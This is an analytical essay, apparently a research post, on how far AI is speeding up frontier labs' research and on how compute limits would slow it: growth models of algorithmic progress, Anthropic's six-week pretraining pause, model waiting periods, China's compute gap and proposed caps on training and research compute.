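The weakest assumption is the constant price. A laboratory that wants more compute quickly may have to outbid others for it or take chips away from paying customers. Suppose the cost of an additional unit rises as K^e. The same reasoning then gives a smaller purchase, and AI's share of the joint effect becomes

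(0.55 + e) / (1 + e)

The table applies this to researchers who have become 2.5 times as fast, and again multiplies the result by METR's 80%.

| Marginal price of compute when research compute doubles | Increase in research compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.5 times | 44% |
| 1.5 times as high | 1.6 times | 57% |
| Twice as high | 1.4 times | 62% |
| Four times as high | 1.2 times | 68% |

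Slow reallocation of compute would have a similar effect. Chips take time to order and install, and a company may not notice at once how much more compute its researchers could use. If Anthropic had made only half of the best adjustment, measured on a logarithmic scale, AI's share would be 57%, and with a third it would be 63%. The share would reach METR's 80% only if Anthropic had not adjusted research compute at all, which seems unlikely after a year of faster research.

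Anthropic's total spending is only a rough indication of how much compute its researchers had. The company's compute costs were $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. The two figures may not cover the same costs, and both include compute for customers. Still, with spending rising that fast, Anthropic had room to give its researchers more chips.

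The two accounts of the acceleration differ partly over what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, one could reasonably credit AI with the whole 80%. Tadepalli's division is more useful for a laboratory that cannot buy more compute, because that laboratory would not get the part of the acceleration that came through additional chips.

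### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon described near-linear growth in capability despite heavy automation. If its measure resembles the ECI, linear growth means that effective compute kept doubling at regular intervals and that automation did not visibly speed it up.

This is evidence against a simple link between the amount of automation and the speed of progress. AI could be doing a large share of the tasks while the remaining ones, or a shortage of experiments, still limit the speed of progress. It could also be helping just enough to offset ideas getting harder to find, in which case growth would have slowed without it. Near-linear growth at one company is compatible with acceleration at another, and it is not far from the lower end of METR's range for Anthropic. But it makes Anthropic's record harder to treat as typical.

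In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. The figure for March was 23%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models.

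Suppose that a task agents complete takes no human time, and that one they fail takes as much as it would have without AI. At these rates, people would do 54% of such tasks themselves, so the same staff could complete about 1.9 times as many as they could without AI, and 1.4 times as many as in March. That would be a large gain for one type of work, but it is not a measure of progress. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and probably favour those that agents do well.

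OpenAI also reported that the median researcher's use of agents cost $2,400 a day at list prices. Researchers at the 90th percentile reached $7,500 a day in mid-August, twice as much as on 10 July, according to dprkay's estimate from a chart that OpenAI had published earlier. If the real cost is a tenth of the list price, as dprkay supposes, the median researcher's $240 a day would rent five H100 chips around the clock at $2 per chip-hour. A thousand such researchers would use 5,000 chips, about 0.3% of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

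At that level, agents take very little compute away from experiments. That would change if agent use kept doubling about every five weeks. After eight more doublings, the same thousand researchers' agents would occupy three quarters of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025. On a fixed budget, the laboratory would have to stop increasing agent use long before that.

### Growing compute behind every measurement

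None of these measurements comes from a laboratory with a fixed budget. You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, about 1% of its annualised compute spending in the third quarter of 2026.

Growing compute supports the measured pace by letting laboratories train larger models and run more experiments. It also lets them run more agents without giving up anything else. The table shows how much this matters for a doubling of overall progress, using Greenblatt's exponents and his assumption that software supplied two thirds of past progress. For simplicity, the calculation attributes the whole acceleration to AI and to the compute bought in response.

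| Explanation of the doubling | Speed-up of labour | Experiment compute, relative to its old path | Overall pace without growth in training compute | Pace if experiment compute had also stayed on its old path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster researchers alone | 5.3 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Faster researchers and more compute for them | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

In Tadepalli's account, AI labour alone would have kept progress only a little above its old pace once training compute stopped growing. Even this is too high for a fixed budget, because it assumes that compute for experiments kept rising steeply, as it had before. If that rise was fourfold over the year, a laboratory on a fixed budget would have had a quarter as much compute for experiments, and its software progress would have been slower by a factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9. The overall pace would then have been about 0.9 times the old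 one if researchers were 5.3 times as fast, and 0.6 times if they were 2.5 times as fast. The real figures would be somewhat higher, because slower progress would have left more easy ideas to find.

By this rough calculation, AI strong enough to help double Anthropic's progress might only have softened the slowdown at a company whose stock of chips stopped growing in October 2025. The measured acceleration therefore does not show that the feedback loop had become strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that this would require each ECI point to add about 15% to research effort. The acceleration does not rule out a self-sustaining loop either, because the models were still improving quickly and the next ones could make the loop stronger.

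*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. The finding, too, is little evidence about a company limited to the chips it has, because a company whose compute spending quadruples each year would not be expected to run short of compute for experiments.

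The most useful missing figure is research compute over time. Faster growth after AI began to help would support Tadepalli's account, while growth along the earlier trend would support Cotra's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate their compute and how much of their research AI performs. Publishing both regularly would let outsiders estimate how much of the acceleration came from better AI and how much from more chips.

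## What happens when compute is restricted

No leading laboratory has had to work with a fixed stock of chips, so the evidence about restricted compute comes from models and from milder restrictions.

### If compute grows more slowly

Growth in compute could slow for purely commercial reasons. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors unsure of their returns would build in steps, waiting to see what each round of products earned, and that larger projects take longer to complete.

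Whitfill and colleagues calculated what such a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. They use the same growth law for algorithmic efficiency as the acceleration forecasts, but with experiment compute, E, as the only research input:

dA/dt ∝ E^λ A^(1−β)

If E grows at a steady rate, efficiency ends up growing at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiment compute grow in step, which gives

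growth in time horizon = γ (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

As before, γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute, and they estimate it at about 0.45. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

GovAI attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software, based on this work. The share is

growth in efficiency / (growth in efficiency + growth in training compute)

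with both rates counted in doublings. It comes to 46% if efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, and training compute grows about 4.4-fold.

If software improved independently of compute, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by 27%, and stopping it would slow it by 54%, leaving 46% of the progress. In Whitfill's model, software progress also depends on growing compute, so halving compute growth would slow progress by 50%, and stopping it would eventually eliminate nearly all progress. With a β of 0.4, software progress would still continue at half its earlier rate two years after compute stopped growing.

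Leaving researchers out of the model makes little difference to the result. When Whitfill and colleagues added them as a second input, halving the growth of compute still slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

One forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth continues at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls after the slowdown begins.

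The delays grow if each doubling of compute adds less than the one before. Whitfill and colleagues saw weak signs of this in the Llama and Qwen models. When they allowed for it, their projected delay in AI completing week-long tasks with 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

Whitfill and colleagues extended a trend in which the time horizon doubles every seven months, but GovAI estimates that it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At the seven-month rate, the 2029 date for month-long tasks was five to seven doublings away when they published their forecast in November 2025. At 131 days each, those doublings would be complete between late 2027 and mid-2028, around when OpenAI expects its compute growth to slow. Most of the four-year delay would then disappear, though later milestones could still be delayed.

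How much a slowdown in compute growth would now delay progress depends on why progress sped up. If each doubling of compute brings more progress than it used to, halving compute growth would still halve the pace, and the time horizon would double about every 8.6 months. But if AI systems have begun to speed up research by themselves, as METR thinks they have at Anthropic, compute is no longer the only research input and a slowdown would delay progress less. Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI systems do not speed up research in this way. Their forecast applies only if a lack of experiment compute holds research back, and it is not evidence that it does.

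### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies need to slow down enough to develop the technology safely. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

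The effect on what AI can eventually do looks much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The main reason is that Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff and AI agents can keep looking for better methods during the six weeks, and the postponed run can use whatever they find. The lost training also matters less and less as later training adds to the total. A much simpler calculation than the AI Futures Project's shows how strong this second effect is. Suppose that training adds continuously to a model's effective compute, and that the rate at which it does so grows by g a year, as a logarithmic rate. If training pauses for d years,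 and a capability would otherwise have arrived M years after the pause began, then

delay = (1/g) ln(1 + (e^(gd) − 1) e^(−gM))

The table assumes a six-week pause, with training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so g is ln 15, or about 2.7.

| Time from the start of the pause until the capability would have arrived | Delay |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 23 days |
| 6 months | 12 days |
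| 1 year | 3 days |
| 2 years | 5 hours |

At this growth rate, a week of training a year from now adds 15 times as much effective compute as a week today, so the company soon makes up for the training it missed.

Several assumptions keep the estimated delay low. If research had stopped along with pretraining, the delay would have been about six weeks. It could also approach six weeks if the capability depended on this particular run, because a company can't always make up for a late start by training an older model further.

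The calculation also ignores any help that the new model would have given to research. Suppose it would have made progress 1.5 times as fast. Six weeks without it would then cost

6 × (1 − 1/1.5) = 2 weeks

A company can easily tolerate a single pause because growth afterwards continues as before, but it would lose time repeatedly if it paused before every new model.

Amodei also proposes a recurring restriction, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland gives these median estimates for a wait that applies throughout the period of rapid progress:

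| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is longer than the wait because every generation of models has to wait, but it is still only a few months because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

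These figures agree partly because they come from one model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right. Lifland also stresses that the estimates for waiting periods are medians of very wide distributions. But a single postponed run sets progress back little as long as research continues and growth is fast afterwards, whatever the model's other details.

### Laboratories with less hardware

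Chinese developers have had less compute than American ones, partly because US export controls limit their access to advanced chips. Their record is the closest thing to a natural experiment on restricted compute, though a poor one.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on the roofs, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They concluded that the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation (90% range 36,000 to 141,000). The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

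A single site does not show how much compute a country has. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, those chips equal about 690,000 H100s, or 40% of the compute OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia.

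Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, Chinese developers get more compute from foreign data centres than from all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, but that a leading US laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart.

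Estimates of how far Chinese models trail US ones also vary. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. In *AI*, a commentary on China's access to US technology, Parekh (2026) puts the lead at 3 to 6 months and expects it to grow to 9.

Lags of this size are about what scaling laws predict if both sides have equally good methods. At 2 to 4 ECI points per doubling of compute, a 3.5-fold disadvantage in training compute lowers a model's score by about 4 to 7 points. The best models gained about 14 points a year, so this gap equals 3 to 6 months of progress. A ninefold disadvantage would put a developer 5 to 11 months behind.

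Less compute for experiments should also have made the methods worse. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. If Chinese software progress were slower by that factor, and software supplied half of all progress, Chinese models would fall almost three months further behind every year. According to Parekh, they have instead stayed close for two years.

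This could mean that experiment compute matters less than Parrack assumes. It could equally mean that Chinese developers did not have to make all the discoveries themselves, because a follower can copy published methods and train on the outputs of better models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee is not neutral, since it wants penalties for such extraction, but Parekh also lists American model outputs among the three things that kept Chinese companies close, along with smuggled Nvidia chips and rented ones.

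Copying matters a great deal to the argument about acceleration because it lets a follower keep pace with the leader even if its own research is slow. If every laboratory had a fixed compute budget, there would be no leader to copy. The Chinese record therefore shows that a developer with less compute can stay within a year of the frontier while others push it forward, but not that the frontier itself would keep moving. The comparison also depends on developers' goals. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, hardware constraints and government policy have led Chinese companies to also compete on other kinds of progress.

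Parekh reports that in November 2026 the US government and American laboratories moved simultaneously to block Chinese developers from using smuggled chips, rented chips and American models' outputs. This may provide a cleaner test of whether compute limits software progress. If the blocks hold and the developers' lag widens once before settling, they will have lost some training compute and some shortcuts. A lag that widens every year would mean their own research is slower, which would be much better evidence of such a limit.

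### Capping training runs or research compute

Governments or companies could also restrict compute on purpose, and different caps would affect different parts of the case for acceleration. A cap on the FLOP in a single training run would end the gains that come from larger runs, which by Forethought's comparison made up about half of past gains. The case for acceleration would then depend entirely on whether software can keep raising effective compute.

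The main attraction of such a cap is its simplicity. Very few companies can train the largest models, and the limit is one number. But efficiency gains would steadily weaken it. Suppose a model would take ten times the permitted compute with today's methods. If efficiency tripled every year, the model would fit under the cap in about two years. If half of that progress depended on larger runs, that would take about four years.

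A run cap would also barely limit research, and could even help it. Final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024. All the chips the company added would be available for experiments and for running AI researchers. If useful experiments have to be close to frontier size, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, a cap would stop them from growing, so each new batch of chips would allow more of them. That would relieve the shortage of experiments that might otherwise hold back acceleration. Training time would also become less of an obstacle, because a larger stock of chips could finish a run of fixed size sooner.

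Lifting the cap could then cause a sudden jump. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that restricting training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the restriction ends or fails suddenly and developers can catch up to where they would have been. Two years of fivefold annual growth in chips would allow a run 25 times the size of the cap. With methods unchanged, that would add about 9 to 19 ECI points at once, equal to 8 to 16 months of progress at the recent rate.

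A cap on research compute makes it more likely that a lack of experiments will hold research back. It also limits how many AI systems a company can run as researchers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies limit the share of compute they use to make AI more capable, and move the rest to customers and safety work. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in such research. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

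A cut from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 on compute, software progress would initially run at about half its old speed if people did the research. If AI systems on the same chips did all of it, labor and compute would both shrink, and progress could fall to about a quarter of its old speed. The cap would therefore slow progress more as automation advanced.

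However, because this cap limits only the share of compute spent on research, research compute would still grow with the company. At Anthropic's fourfold yearly growth in compute spending, 15% of the company's compute would, after about a year, equal the amount that 64% provided before the cap. Larsen and Dean's estimated delay is also about a year. A longer delay would require lowering the cap over time or limiting the absolute amount of research compute.

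Even an absolute limit would not necessarily prevent self-sustaining acceleration. In the growth law, less research input slows progress but does not change the returns to research, r. If AI labour is the only input and λ is 0.6, cutting that labour fourfold makes each doubling of efficiency take 2.3 times as long. In the earlier accelerating example, the first ten doublings would take more than 13 years instead of six, but each would still be faster than the last. Progress under the cap would fail to accelerate only if experiments were hard to replace with more thinking, or if r was too low even without the cap.

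The practical objection is that research compute is hard to define and check. Larsen and Dean admit many edge cases, such as answers to customers that the company later trains on. They propose that companies log and classify every job on their chips and let an independent auditor verify the totals. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any limit on research inputs, including a waiting period, needs such records, because a company could otherwise break the rule on chips that nobody monitors. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider a research cap about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows progress immediately and the waiting period helps more in the long run.

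A cap on a laboratory's total compute avoids the classification problem, because inspectors would only have to count chips. It limits training, experiments and AI researchers together, and comes closest to the fixed budget that the theory of self-sustaining acceleration assumes. But unlike a research cap, it also restricts service to customers, and it lets the company choose what to give up. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between research and inference. Under a total cap, a company with that split could nearly double its research compute by turning away most of its customers, although it would lose the revenue that pays for the chips.
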